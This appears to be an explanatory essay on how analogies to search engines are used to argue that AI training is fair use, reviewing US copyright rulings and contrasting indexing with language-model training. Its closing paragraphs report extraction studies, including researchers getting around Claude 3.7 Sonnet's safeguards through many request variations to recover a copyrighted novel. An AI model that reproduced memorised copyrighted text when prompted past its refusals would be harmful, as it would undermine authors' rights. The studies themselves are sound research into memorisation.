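# How accepted technologies are used to justify new AI practices

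## How an accepted technology becomes the standard for a new one

Courts and regulators often face new uses of artificial intelligence (AI) that no law yet addresses by name. Developers and their lawyers and lobbyists tend to argue that the new practice should be permitted because it resembles something society already permits. They have likened training an AI model to indexing the web, a database of faces to a search engine, and a new medical device to one already on sale.

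One argument for letting AI developers copy works without permission is that search engines may already copy the web without asking. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, makes this argument in *Search Engines, AI, And The Long Fight Over Fair Use* (January 2026). According to EFF, copyright owners had already sued over the photocopier and the video recorder when they attacked search engines as infringement machines, and courts answered that copying in order to understand, index and locate information is lawful. EFF places training in the same tradition because developers copy works to extract statistical patterns, not to republish them. The argument depends on the claim that both kinds of copying serve the same purpose, automated analysis.

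In *Analogical Reasoning*, the Harvard law professor Sunstein (2021) divides this kind of reasoning into five steps. First, a source case has features x, y and z. Second, a target case has x and y, and a new feature, q. Third, the law treats the source case in a certain way. Fourth, some principle explains why. Fifth, the target case falls under the same principle, so it should get the same treatment. If search is the source case and AI training is the target, x might be the copying of whole works, y the automated analysis of the copies, z the links that send readers to the original, and q the new text that a model writes.

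Sunstein calls the fourth step, finding the principle, the most difficult, and EFF's argument shows why. EFF gives two explanations of why search is lawful: copying for analysis is legitimate in itself, and search does not substitute for the works it copies. If the principle is the first explanation, x and y are enough to make training lawful. If it is the second, z and q matter a great deal, and someone has to find out whether a model's output substitutes for the works in its training data.

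Whether an analogy holds depends on the justification for the earlier decision, not on likeness alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, the philosopher Grant Lamond writes that knives resemble guns if the issue is weapons and teaspoons if the issue is cutlery. Some sceptics, whose view *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* describes, go further and hold that a case about an artichoke resembles a case about a Buick only once a legal principle covers both, so the principle, not the resemblance, decides the outcome.

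### Index, cache, model and training

An index is a data structure that records which words occur in which documents. If a search engine copies three web pages, its index might contain the entry "harbour: pages 1 and 3", and a search for "harbour" would return links to those two pages. The engine has to copy every page to build the index, but people use the finished index to find pages and follow the links to read them. A cache is a temporary copy of a page or file that the operator keeps to serve it faster or when the original is unavailable. People can read a cached page in full, which makes caching look more like republication than indexing does.

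A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or sound on request. Lee (2025), a legal scholar, told a US Senate committee that one judge had described language models as tools that can "generate diverse text", among other things. A language model produces text by repeatedly computing a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each word fragment) given the text so far, selecting one and adding it to the text. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are often many billions of numbers.

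Training sets a model's weights. The developer first copies a very large body of text. The training program then gives the model a passage and computes an error from the probability p that the model assigned to the word that actually came next. The error is usually −log p, which is zero if the model was certain of the right word and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this across the whole body of text. Developers copy so much text because a network picks out patterns more accurately the more examples it is trained on, as the investor Kai-Fu Lee observes in a passage quoted in *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*.

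Indexing and training therefore both begin with wholesale copying but produce different things. Unlike an index, a model's weights hold no addresses, so a model by itself cannot reliably send a reader to the page that a pattern came from. People disagree about what else the weights hold, and they use metaphors in this dispute too. *AI is Like…*, a review of comparisons in AI policy by the legal researcher Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, records two of them. Artists suing over image generators called the systems collage tools that keep compressed copies of the training images. Others replied that the systems store no such copies and work more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting.

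### The four fair use factors

Fair use is the American defence to a claim of copyright infringement. The statute, which CALI's *Chapter 12* reproduces, requires a court to consider four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education. Under this factor courts ask whether the use is transformative, that is, whether the copier had a purpose different from the original's or gave the material a different character.
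2. The nature of the copyrighted work. A novel generally has stronger protection than a collection of facts.
3. The amount and substantiality of the portion taken, relative to the whole work.
4. The effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value. Market substitution, where the new product takes the place of the copied work, belongs here.

A court weighs the four factors together, and the comparison with search helps a model developer more on some than on others. It helps a good deal on the third, because search engines also copy entire pages and the law allows it. It helps little on the fourth, because the effect on a market depends on what a product offers its users, and a search engine offers a list of links while a model offers a finished answer.

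### What a comparison does to a dispute

Comparing a new technology to an older one can determine which body of law applies to it. In *Structuring Techlaw* (2021), the law professors Crootof and Ard illustrate this with *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo*, a 2014 US Supreme Court case. Aereo rented small antennas to subscribers, who used them to record broadcast television and send it to their own devices. The company likened its service to a home antenna and a digital video recorder, both of which courts had found lawful in earlier cases. The majority likened it to cable transmission, which would infringe copyright. The dissent likened the same service to a copy shop that gives its patrons a library card, which would have put the responsibility on the users.

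AI companies face a similar question under Section 230, the American statute that shields online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's maker is likely to be immune if the chatbot counts as a kind of search engine, as The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* explains, but is responsible for what the chatbot writes if the chatbot counts as a provider of content. The wording of the question can matter too. Crootof and Ard point out that asking whether Uber is a data company or a taxi service suggests that it cannot fall under the rules for both. Asking whether any existing category fits suggests that legislators should write a new law.

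The comparison can also shift the burden of proof to the objector, because calling a new practice a version of an old one places it under technology law's permissive default from the start. On Crootof and Ard's account, legislators by default hold back until someone shows a sufficiently likely and serious harm. The people who stand to be harmed must then make the case, though they are often numerous, scattered and badly placed to organise, while the firms that profit are few and well funded. Doctors and officials knew of the health risks of leaded petrol in the 1920s, but industry lobbyists held off regulation for more than fifty years. The burden is reversed for new drugs in the United States, where a company must produce evidence of safety before it may sell one.

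This shift in the burden of proof happens mostly in argument and seldom in formal law. In an American copyright suit, the defendant has to prove fair use, whatever it compares its practice to. The theory of legal reasoning does not support the shift either. A court must follow a binding precedent or explain why the new case differs. An analogy does not bind in this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and a court may decline to extend a decision whose reasoning it finds unpersuasive. The proponent of a new practice should therefore have to show that the reason for permitting the old practice also applies to the new one before the objector has to prove a difference.

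The least visible effect is on the baseline against which people measure harm. When the US Supreme Court upheld the taking of DNA from arrested people in *Maryland v. King* (2013), it described the mouth swab as the modern equivalent of fingerprinting, which made the intrusion look small compared with what the police already did. EFF proposes a baseline for AI when it urges courts to ask whether training is "transformative and non-substitutive" and to disregard speculation about market share. By that standard, an author whose novel a developer copies loses nothing unless the model's output replaces the novel. If the baseline is instead a world in which developers pay for licences, the author has lost a fee. EFF argues that licensing from millions of owners would be impractical and that only the largest companies could afford it. That may be right, but it is an argument about the cost of licensing,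 and it needs evidence that doesn't depend on the comparison with search engines.

Comparisons with feared technologies, by contrast, favor stricter rules. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research (2025)* finds that nuclear models appear dominant in proposals about global catastrophic risk. Someone who accepts that comparison will expect AI to be licensed and inspected, and developers to prove it is safe.

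### Dangerous analogies and entrenched ones

Crootof and Ard regard analogy as irreplaceable, and they want lawyers who use it to identify a technology's "legally salient characteristics", the traits that matter given the purpose of the rule in question. For example, the fact that a wagon and a car both have four wheels matters for a rule about axles but not for a speed limit. A rule's purpose can also be contested. In 1916, a federal court had to decide whether a statute on the forfeiture of wagons that carried liquor into prohibited areas also applied to a car. A judge who looked to the aim of stopping the liquor could have said yes, but this court read the statute as covering only wagons.

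They call an analogy dangerous when it carries an old rule across to a new technology without regard to the relevant differences. Their clearest example is the submarine. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 required submarines, like surface warships, to see to the safety of a merchant vessel's passengers and crew before sinking it. A submarine has no room for extra passengers and cannot safely escort a ship to port, and in the Second World War navies widely ignored the rule. In a case closer to AI, some researchers defended the open publication of research by pointing to software security, where publishing a flaw helps others repair it. The comparison leaves out that software can be patched more quickly than a society can adapt to a new means of deception.

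The term "analogical entrenchment" describes how a poor comparison becomes hard to remove. People value settled rules, even flawed ones, and the choice of rules influences what engineers build next. The submarine treaties, for example, still bind their parties. Disability advocates used the idea of the internet as a "place" to apply the law on places of public accommodation to websites and make them accessible, but their success arguably drew attention away from the rest of the internet's infrastructure. The risk is greatest before a technology's uses have settled.

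This argument relies on well-chosen examples, so it does not show how often comparisons fail. The failures do not all favour developers, because a hasty comparison can forbid too much as well as permit too much. For example, American courts applied the old tort of trespass to goods to spam, and the doctrine was then extended to useful web-crawling programs.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) draw a more sweeping conclusion in *The Digital Gorilla*. They describe an "analogy trap" in which regulators treat AI as a product, then a platform, then infrastructure, and end up with contradictory rules. They propose treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. One of their parallels is Bitcoin, which American law treats as property for tax purposes and as a commodity for market regulation. This is not obviously a failure, since taxation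 and market regulation involve different questions, and on Crootof and Ard's view the best comparison should change with the question. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also grant that analogy is a normal and often successful way for institutions to learn.

### Comparisons outside the courtroom

Maas traces the influence of metaphors through five stages, the last of which is legislation and the courts. Metaphors first affect which inventions attract money and talent. For instance, "computer on wheels" may have helped to keep engineers interested in electric cars during a slump. Metaphors also affect which academic fields study a technology's effects, and which of those effects reach the political agenda. Within policymaking, they make some remedies more prominent and others less so. Officials who think of AI as a product will think of product-safety law, which barely addresses risks during development.

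Maas also catalogues 55 analogies for AI, grouped by what they concern: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for and what its effects are. They include "software", "the new electricity", "alien" and "weapon". Most do not compare AI with a technology that the law has already accepted, so the argument from search engines is a special case of a much broader habit of comparing AI to other things. It is unusually powerful, though, because courts have already ruled on search engines.

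The strength of such effects is less certain. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people read about crime described as either a beast or a virus. Most readers in both groups favoured law and order, but the majority was smaller in the virus group, which gave more weight to measures resembling public health. Maas therefore asks for better ways to choose among metaphors for AI rather than naming a correct one. Others have proposed tests for making that choice.

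### The case for arguing from what is already accepted

Lawyers have good reasons to reason by analogy. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Significance of Reasoning By Analogy & Precedent in Legal Argument* gives three: like cases deserve like treatment, people can plan around settled standards, and comparisons often resolve questions that first principles can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasizes predictability most. Judges with different outlooks apply law written by many people at different times, and close analogies make their decisions easier to predict. A developer that studied the search cases before copying anything was using the law as intended. But the principle of treating like cases alike gives no reason to repeat a decision that was wrong in the first place.

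Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that people have tended to marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate, and that the laws often protect whoever is already established. The Catholic Church at first welcomed the printing press as a "divine art" and later drew up an index of prohibited books. A Brooklyn newspaper warned in 1899 that magazines would leave millions unable to concentrate. In 1954 a US Senate subcommittee held hearings on comic books and juvenile delinquency, and publishers responded by censoring themselves for decades. Dickinson concludes that general rules on fraud, contract and injury, which are far older than the technologies they now govern, are usually enough.

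The history is a good reason not to treat alarm as evidence of harm, but it is selective, since it leaves out cases such as leaded petrol, where the people who gave warnings were right. Dickinson's conclusion also gives a developer less support than it may seem to. A general rule that survives a change of technology can prohibit a new practice as well as permit it, as the law against fraud does when someone commits fraud with a chatbot. In copyright, the four-factor test carries over from search engines to AI models, but a court has to apply it to the facts of training, as earlier courts applied it to the facts of search.

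## How search indexing and caching came to be lawful

No American statute expressly permits search engines to copy the web. Search engines copied first, and courts later approved particular services in five main rulings between 2003 and 2015. In each ruling, the judges described in detail what the service copied and what it showed the public. Some of those details were conditions of acceptance, the facts a court, legislature or regulator relied on when it permitted a practice. Madigan writes in *Generative AI and Copyright Infringement*, a policy memo that takes the copyright owners' side, that AI developers rely most on the last of the five rulings, the Google Books case.

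### Thumbnails

Leslie Kelly photographed the American West and used the pictures to draw visitors to a website that sold advertising space, books and travel packages. In January 1999 the search engine Arriba Soft copied 35 of Kelly's pictures with a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and copies what it finds. Arriba's software made a small, low-resolution version of each picture, called a thumbnail, and deleted the full-size copy. People who searched saw a page of thumbnails.

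In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft Corporation* (2003), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against Kelly on the thumbnails. The court reasoned that Kelly had made the pictures for people to enjoy, while Arriba used them to help people find things. The low resolution mattered a good deal, because a thumbnail blurs when enlarged and anyone who wanted a usable picture still had to visit Kelly's site. The court also concluded that Kelly's market would not suffer even if every search engine did the same, since the thumbnails would still guide people to the site. It treated the copying of whole pictures as neutral, because people would struggle to recognise part of a picture. Only the creative nature of the photographs counted in Kelly's favour, and only slightly.

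The decision does not cover full-size pictures. For some months, clicking a thumbnail had opened an Arriba page that showed the original at full size by in-line linking, in which a page tells the user's browser to fetch a picture from another site and display it as part of the page. The same court had held in 2002 that this infringed copyright, as the Congressional Research Service's *“Fair Use” on the Internet* records. It then withdrew that opinion and sent the question back to the trial court because neither side had properly raised the issue.

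Arriba had also deleted the thumbnails when Kelly objected, and set its crawler to skip the sites they came from. The judges mentioned this in their account of the facts but did not rely on it when weighing the four fair use factors.

### Cached pages

In January 2004 Blake Field, a lawyer and author, wrote 51 works in three days and put them on a free website. He then sued Google for $2.55 million because its search results offered a "Cached" link to Google's stored copy of each page, which Google kept for about 14 to 20 days. In *Field v. Google Inc* (2006), the federal trial court in Nevada ruled for Google and found that Field had manufactured the claim in the hope of making money.

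The case depended on two conventions for instructing crawlers. Site owners use a robots.txt file, an industry standard since 1994, to tell crawlers which parts of a site to stay out of. They use the no-archive tag, a line of code in a page, to let a search engine list the page but ask it not to offer a cached copy. Field knew about the tag and deliberately left it out, and he wrote a robots.txt file that allowed every crawler. The court treated this as an implied licence, permission that an owner gives by conduct instead of words.

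The court also ruled for Google on several other grounds, including fair use. Cached copies let people read a page when its site was down, check what had changed since Google's last visit, and see their search terms highlighted in the text. Each copy carried a notice that it was only a snapshot, with two links to the current page, and Google placed no advertising on it. Google also removed the links to Field's pages as soon as it learned of the lawsuit, before Field had served the papers. The judge counted this good faith as an extra factor in Google's favour.

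*Field* is weaker authority for copying the web than it may seem. Field complained only about the copy that reached a user who clicked the link, so the court did not have to decide whether the crawler's first copy infringed. Field had given the works away and never earned anything from them, so there was no market for Google to harm. The implied licence also depended on what Field knew. An owner who had never heard of the no-archive tag, or did not know how a company planned to use a page, could hardly have consented by staying silent.

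Proskauer's *Parker v. Search Engines, Part II* (2008) reports that a later court followed *Field* on the implied licence and dismissed most of another author's claims over caching. The court let part of the case continue because the author said that the search engines kept showing the pages after the suit began, and a lawsuit may revoke a licence that nobody paid for.

### Pictures as pointers

Perfect 10 sold subscriptions to photographs of nude models, and other websites republished the pictures without permission. Google's image search indexed those websites, stored thumbnails of the pictures on Google's computers, and displayed the full-size versions by in-line linking to the sites that held them. It did not index the password-protected part of Perfect 10's site.

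In *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Amazon* (2007), the Ninth Circuit treated Google's thumbnails differently from the full-size pictures, using what the trial judge had called the "server test". Under this test, a computer's owner displays a picture, for copyright purposes, only if the computer stores the picture and sends it out. Google stored the thumbnails, so it needed a defence for them. It did not store the full-size pictures and sent users' browsers only an address, so it was not directly infringing the display right, even if users thought they were looking at a single Google page.

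The fair use defence succeeded for the thumbnails. The Ninth Circuit wrote that a search engine turns an image into "a pointer directing a user to a source of information". According to *9th Circuit Finds Google Not Liable for Copyright* (2007), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the court weighed all four fair use factors in light of copyright's purposes and found a significant public benefit.

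Perfect 10 had a stronger argument about market harm than Kelly did. It had licensed a company to sell reduced-size pictures for mobile phones, and people could save Google's thumbnails to their phones for free. The trial judge counted this against Google. The appeals court called the harm hypothetical because the trial judge had not found that anyone had downloaded a thumbnail to a phone. Evidence of such downloads might have changed how the court weighed the fair use factors.

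The ruling also left open whether Google was liable for helping others to infringe and whether the safe harbours gave it immunity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Internet Search Engines*.

### Searching inside books

Starting in 2004, several research libraries let Google scan their collections. Thirteen universities later pooled their digital copies in an organisation called HathiTrust, which had 80 member institutions and more than ten million works by the time the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Authors Guild, Inc. v. Hathitrust* (2014). Unless the copyright owner agreed to more, a public search showed only which pages contained a term and how many times it appeared on each. It showed none of the text, though HathiTrust held four complete copies of each work, two of them on backup tapes.

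The court held that the search function was fair use and called it "quintessentially transformative" because a list of page numbers has a different purpose from a book. According to a summary by the U.S. Copyright Office, the court also accepted the stored copies as reasonably necessary to run the service and guard against data loss. Harm to the authors' market counted only if the new use substituted for the original (Association of Research Libraries, 2014), and people don't read a list of page numbers in place of a book.

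HathiTrust also gave full texts to people who could not read print because of a disability. The court held that this use was fair even though it was not transformative. It was not transformative because these readers wanted the books for the same reason as everyone else. Madigan recounts that the judges relied on a congressional report that gave copying for blind readers as an example of fair use, and on the fact that publishers seldom produced books in the formats these readers needed.

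Google's service went further than HathiTrust's because it was commercial and showed some of the text. Judge Pierre Leval, whose 1990 article had introduced the idea of transformative use, wrote the Second Circuit's opinion in *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015). He began by acknowledging that the dispute "tests the boundaries of fair use".

Google had scanned more than 20 million books, most of them non-fiction and out of print. A search listed the books that contained a term, with the number of times it appeared in each, and showed up to three "snippets" from any one book. To illustrate the value of snippets, the court described someone who wants to read about Einstein's theories and finds a book that uses the name 39 times. That person can skip the book if a snippet shows that Einstein is the author's cat.

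Google had built many restrictions into the snippets:

- A snippet was normally an eighth of a page, or three lines of a 24-line page.
- A search for a term showed no more than three snippets from a book and no more than one from a page, and repeating the search from another computer brought up the same three.
- Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one whole page in every ten, which withheld about 22% of the text.
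- It showed no snippets at all from dictionaries, cookbooks and books of short poems, where a few lines might be all that a reader wanted.

Users could not freely read the other 78% of a book either. The authors' lawyers paid researchers to run searches on their clients' books over a period of weeks, but the researchers never retrieved as much as 16% of a book's text, and most of what they collected was scattered fragments. The court said that a coherent block of 16% would have raised "a very different question", and it repeatedly limited its approval to the snippet function as Google then ran it.

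The judges admitted that snippets would cause authors to lose some sales. A student who needs to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio can read "1921" in a snippet and never open the biography it comes from. But copyright protects an author's expression, not the facts in a book, so the judges gave such lost sales little weight. The effect on the market had to be significant to weigh against fair use.

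The authors also argued that Google had taken a market for licences, citing schemes under which publishers licensed the display of their books online. The court answered that those schemes let people read substantial portions of a book, whereas Google supplied information about books, which authors have no exclusive right to supply. It said the authors' claim "would be strong" if Google had put the scans themselves online. For the same reason, the court took seriously the argument that hackers might steal the scans, and rejected it only after Google had shown that it kept them on computers walled off from the public internet.

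Google displayed no advertising on the service and took no payment when someone followed a link to buy a book. This helped Google's case, but the court did not require it, since reviewers, historians and newspapers also make fair use of other people's work for profit. The court also described text mining as a use that the scans made possible. Google's "ngrams" tool, which charts how often a word or phrase appears over the centuries, draws on whole books but shows users only statistics.

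### The safe harbours of 1998

Congress gave search engines protection separate from fair use in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Section 512 of the copyright statute contains four safe harbours, which cover transmitting data, caching, hosting users' material and providing tools for finding information. A service that qualifies does not have to pay damages, though a court can still issue a narrow order against it. The safe harbours limit what a copyright owner can recover but do not change the rules on infringement, so a search engine that fails to qualify may still win on fair use.

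To qualify for this protection, a service must have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers and must accommodate the standard technical measures that owners use to identify or protect their works. Each safe harbour also has its own duties.

The caching safe harbour covers temporary copies of a page, made automatically for later users. The operator must pass the page on unaltered and refresh it when the site's owner instructs it to through an accepted industry protocol. It must not interfere with technology that returns information to the original site, such as a visitor counter, and must keep any password or payment barrier in place. If the original site has taken down infringing material, the operator must promptly remove its cached copy after receiving notice of the takedown.

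The safe harbour for search tools covers infringement that results from referring or linking users to a page with infringing material. The operator is protected only if it doesn't know of the infringement, or of facts that make it obvious, or if it removes the link quickly once it does know. It must also act on a valid notice from the copyright owner. It loses protection if it profits directly from infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control. The operator has no general duty to search for infringement, so copyright owners have to find it themselves.

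The court in *Field* applied the caching safe harbour generously. It held that storing pages for 14 to 20 days was "temporary" by analogy with an earlier case, in which America Online had stored discussion-group postings for about 14 days. The statute also requires the site's owner to have sent the material to another person at that person's request, and the court accepted Google's own crawler as that person. Field also disputed whether Google met the requirement that an automatic process store the pages for users who request them from the original site. The court answered that Google's process was automatic and that one of its main purposes was to let people read pages they had failed to reach directly. The parties did not dispute the other requirements, such as refreshing pages and keeping password barriers in place, so the ruling gives little indication of how strictly a court would enforce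 them.

### Services that resembled search and lost

Meltwater sold a news-monitoring service to companies. It argued that it was a search engine and deserved the same treatment as Arriba and Google. Like them, it crawled the web and indexed what it found. Subscribers received reports on keywords they chose. Each result contained a headline, a link, the opening words of the article and a passage around the keyword. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency that makes its money from licences, sued over 33 articles. Meltwater had reproduced between 4.5% and 61% of the text of each.

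In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a federal trial court in New York rejected Meltwater's fair use defence. Judge Denise Cote considered how often readers went on to the original articles. Meltwater's subscribers clicked through from its excerpts about 0.08% of the time, compared with 56% for Google News. The two figures came from different kinds of data, but that can't explain so wide a gap. Judge Cote concluded that Meltwater's reports substituted for the news, and that using the same technology as a search engine does not entitle a company to the legal protection search engines receive.

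Meltwater also argued that AP had given it an implied licence, because the websites carrying AP's articles had not used robots.txt to keep Meltwater's crawler out. The ability to opt out had helped Google against an owner who knew about it, but the judge refused to extend the idea to AP, which had never agreed to the arrangement. Doing so would have required owners to prevent copying, when the law requires the copier to get permission. The parties settled a few months later, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

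*Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018) came before the same appeals court that had approved Google Books. TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock and made the broadcasts searchable by their captions. For $500 a month, its clients could search for a word, watch as many clips of up to ten minutes as they liked, and save and share them. Fox challenged the clips but not the search function.

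The court accepted that the clips were somewhat transformative, because they let people find the few minutes they wanted without watching days of television. TVEyes still lost. News items are short, so a ten-minute clip would usually show a client everything that Fox had broadcast on a subject. The success of TVEyes showed that people would pay for such access, so the company was taking licence fees that Fox could have earned. The plaintiffs in the Google Books case had also claimed a lost licensing market, but they failed because Google gave people information about books, whereas TVEyes gave them the programmes.

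The Supreme Court then narrowed the idea of transformative use in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Warhol had made a series of portraits of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. When Prince died in 2016, the foundation licensed one of them to a magazine publisher for $10,000, and Goldsmith received nothing. The foundation argued that Warhol had given the photograph a new meaning. The Court held, seven to two, that new meaning was not enough to tip the first factor in the foundation's favor. In this setting, the photograph and the portrait had substantially the same purpose, to illustrate a magazine article about Prince, so the foundation needed some further justification for copying.

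*Warhol* matters because lower courts had come to treat a finding of transformative use as almost conclusive evidence of fair use. A study of earlier decisions by the law professor Jiarui Liu, which Madigan cites, found that courts that called a use transformative went on to find it fair 94% of the time. Madigan concludes that *Warhol* seriously weakens the search rulings as support for AI training. That may be true of their broadest language, such as the remark in *Perfect 10* that a search engine puts pictures in a new context. The rulings themselves are less vulnerable, because search had a different purpose from the works it copied, the courts explained why it needed whole copies, and the majority in *Warhol* cited the Google Books decision with approval.

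*Warhol* makes it harder to assume that a transformative use does not affect the original's market. In the search cases, a different purpose usually did mean a different market. Bruni argues in *Training on Trial* that this does not always hold when the new use is AI training.

### The conditions of acceptance for search

Four conditions recur in these rulings, though not every service met all of them and the courts did not weigh them equally. People who cite search to justify new AI practices often leave some of them out. EFF, for example, mentions in its defence of AI training that search does not substitute for the works it copies, but does not mention how little search engines displayed or how owners could opt out.

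1. Search pointed users to the source. Thumbnails led to the photographer's website, cached pages linked to the live page, and Google Books identified the book and sometimes showed where to buy or borrow it. A link alone was not enough, since Meltwater also provided links and hardly anyone followed them.
2. The services displayed much less than they copied, and kept the complete copies away from the public. Cached pages are the exception. Google showed those in full, but Field had already made them free for anyone to read.
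3. Owners had an exit. They could use robots.txt or the no-archive tag, and from 2005 a rights holder could remove a book from snippet view with an online form. This condition was central only in *Field*. In the Google Books case the court described the form but did not include it among the restrictions that made snippets acceptable. (European data-protection law gives individuals a separate right to ask search engines to remove certain results about them.)
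4. Search took little of the market for the original. This condition carried the most weight, and the courts tested it against evidence such as the 16% that the authors' researchers managed to read and the 0.08% of excerpts that Meltwater's subscribers clicked. They tolerated some lost sales, but TVEyes lost on this ground even though its service was partly transformative.

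## Training a generative model compared with building a search index

Indexing and training diverge once the text has been copied, and three short sentences are enough to show how:

1. The ferry left the harbour.
2. The ferry left at noon.
3. A storm closed the harbour.

### Three sentences, indexed and modelled

An indexing program records the sentence and position of every word. "Harbour" is the fifth word of sentences 1 and 3, so its entry is 1:5 and 3:5. A very simple language model goes through the same sentences and counts which words follow each word. "The" occurs four times, twice before "ferry" and twice before "harbour", so the model gives each a probability of ½ after "the".

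| Word | Index entry | Next-word probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3:1 | storm 1 |
| at | 2:4 | noon 1 |
| closed | 3:3 | the 1 |
| ferry | 1:2, 2:2 | left 1 |
| harbour | 1:5, 3:5 | end of sentence 1 |
| left | 1:3, 2:3 | the ½, at ½ |
| noon | 2:5 | end of sentence 1 |
| storm | 3:2 | closed 1 |
| the | 1:1, 1:4, 2:1, 3:4 | ferry ½, harbour ½ |

If someone searches the index for "ferry" and "harbour", the program finds sentences 1 and 2 under "ferry" and sentences 1 and 3 under "harbour", so it returns sentence 1. The result is always the location of something a person wrote.

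The model returns text. If it starts with "a", it continues with "storm closed the", followed by either "ferry" or "harbour". Half the time it produces "a storm closed the harbour", which copies sentence 3 word for word. A quarter of the time it produces "a storm closed the ferry left at noon", which nobody wrote. Nobody can tell from the probabilities that the first result is a copy, or trace it to its source.

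The example also undermines the common claims that an index holds no text and that a model holds no copies. Anyone who sorts the index entries by position gets all three sentences back. Real search engines also store the text, as Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026) points out in defending the training of AI models. Search engines withheld the text from the public by limiting what they displayed. The model can reproduce sentence 3 because "storm" occurs only once in the data, so only one word can follow it.

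The index is much easier to correct than the model. To remove sentence 3 from the index, an operator deletes every entry that begins with 3, leaving the same index as if it had been built from only the first two sentences. An operator who kept the model's original counts could subtract the ones that came from sentence 3, which would raise the probability of "ferry" after "the" to ⅔ and lower that of "harbour" to ⅓. But an operator who had only the probabilities could not work out what to subtract.

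### From word counts to weights

A large language model stores weights instead of a table of counts. The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them to reduce the error, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual continuation. Suppose the small model at first assigns equal probability to all ten possible continuations of "the" (nine words and the end of the sentence). Its error is then −log 0.1, or about 2.30. The average error is lowest, at 0.69, when "ferry" and "harbour" each have a probability of ½.

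A neural network does the same with far more context. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the example of a model that, given "drink red wine with", assigns a 35% probability to "chicken" and 20% to "beef". OpenAI says that training corrects such predictions without storing any particular excerpt in the model, and that the company judges progress mainly by how well the model predicts text outside its training data.

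The Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this step as a guess-and-check process that makes the model better at reproducing its training data. It quotes an OpenAI presentation saying that the training objective made models "want to regurgitate".

Both descriptions fit the mathematics. A model's error is lowest when it predicts the exact next word of its training text. But a model that sees most passages only once or a few times reduces its error mainly by learning patterns that many passages share. It can learn passages that occur hundreds of times word for word. OpenAI acknowledges that a model has no way, at this stage of training, to distinguish a common idiom from a copyrighted passage that many websites quote.

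Removal is also harder, because all the passages affect the same weights. The surest way to remove a book's influence is to retrain the model without the book. Developers can more cheaply teach a model to refuse requests for the text, or filter its output, but both methods leave the weights able to produce the text. According to the Authors Guild, OpenAI deleted its copies of files from Library Genesis (LibGen), a website that distributes pirated books, in the summer of 2022. It had already trained GPT-3 on them, and deleting them did not change that model.

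### How much training text models reproduce

The search rulings relied on evidence that the public could see little of what the services had copied. Experiments are needed to tell whether the same is true of a model, and many of the recent ones come from litigation in New York, where authors and news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini. In September 2026 the parties asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The news results below come from OpenAI's separate *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the publishers' cases.

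| Text | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 212 books | OpenAI's expert searched 95 million outputs from 20 million real ChatGPT conversations | 14 matches, the longest 122 words |
| 212 books | The authors' expert sent 5.3 million prompts, most of them passages from the books with an instruction to continue | Matches in 0.53% of attempts, the longest 1,899 words |
| News articles | OpenAI's expert searched 20 million real conversations | 24 matches |
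| 19 news articles | OpenAI's expert sent 9,400 prompts designed to extract the text | On average, 2.3% of an article |
| News articles | The publishers' experts sent over 250 million prompts, using non-public models and special settings | Some text from under 2.6% of the articles, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |

These are OpenAI's accounts of both sides' experiments, and the publishers and authors dispute what the experiments show. The figures for ordinary use are good evidence that few people use ChatGPT to read books, but weaker evidence of what someone could obtain by trying, because most of the 20 million conversations presumably had nothing to do with the books.

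In the Google Books case, the court considered how much of a book determined researchers could extract, which was at most about 16%. OpenAI says that the authors' expert extracted far less. His longest passage was 1,899 words, or 0.62% of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. But the two percentages measure different things, because the 16% was a total of scattered fragments, whereas the 1,899 words were one continuous passage, far longer than any snippet Google displayed.

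The results also depend on OpenAI's precautions. The company removes duplicate passages from its training data, trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and checks their output with a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that quickly tests whether a sequence of words is probably on a list. The list covers only sequences that OpenAI found to be at particular risk, since checking every output against trillions of words is impractical. Google's limits on snippets, by contrast, covered every book it displayed.

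Academic researchers have extracted much more from some other models. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper and colleagues (2025) used 50 books to test 17 models whose weights anyone can download. They gave a model a short passage and calculated the probability that it would produce the next words exactly. Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel so thoroughly that the researchers could generate nearly the whole book from the opening words of its first chapter.

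Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) then tested commercial products in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*. They asked each model to continue a book's opening and, if it complied, kept asking for more. They recovered 76.8% of the same Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8%, but only after the researchers got around its safeguards by trying many variations of the request. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced 4% before it refused to continue. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models.

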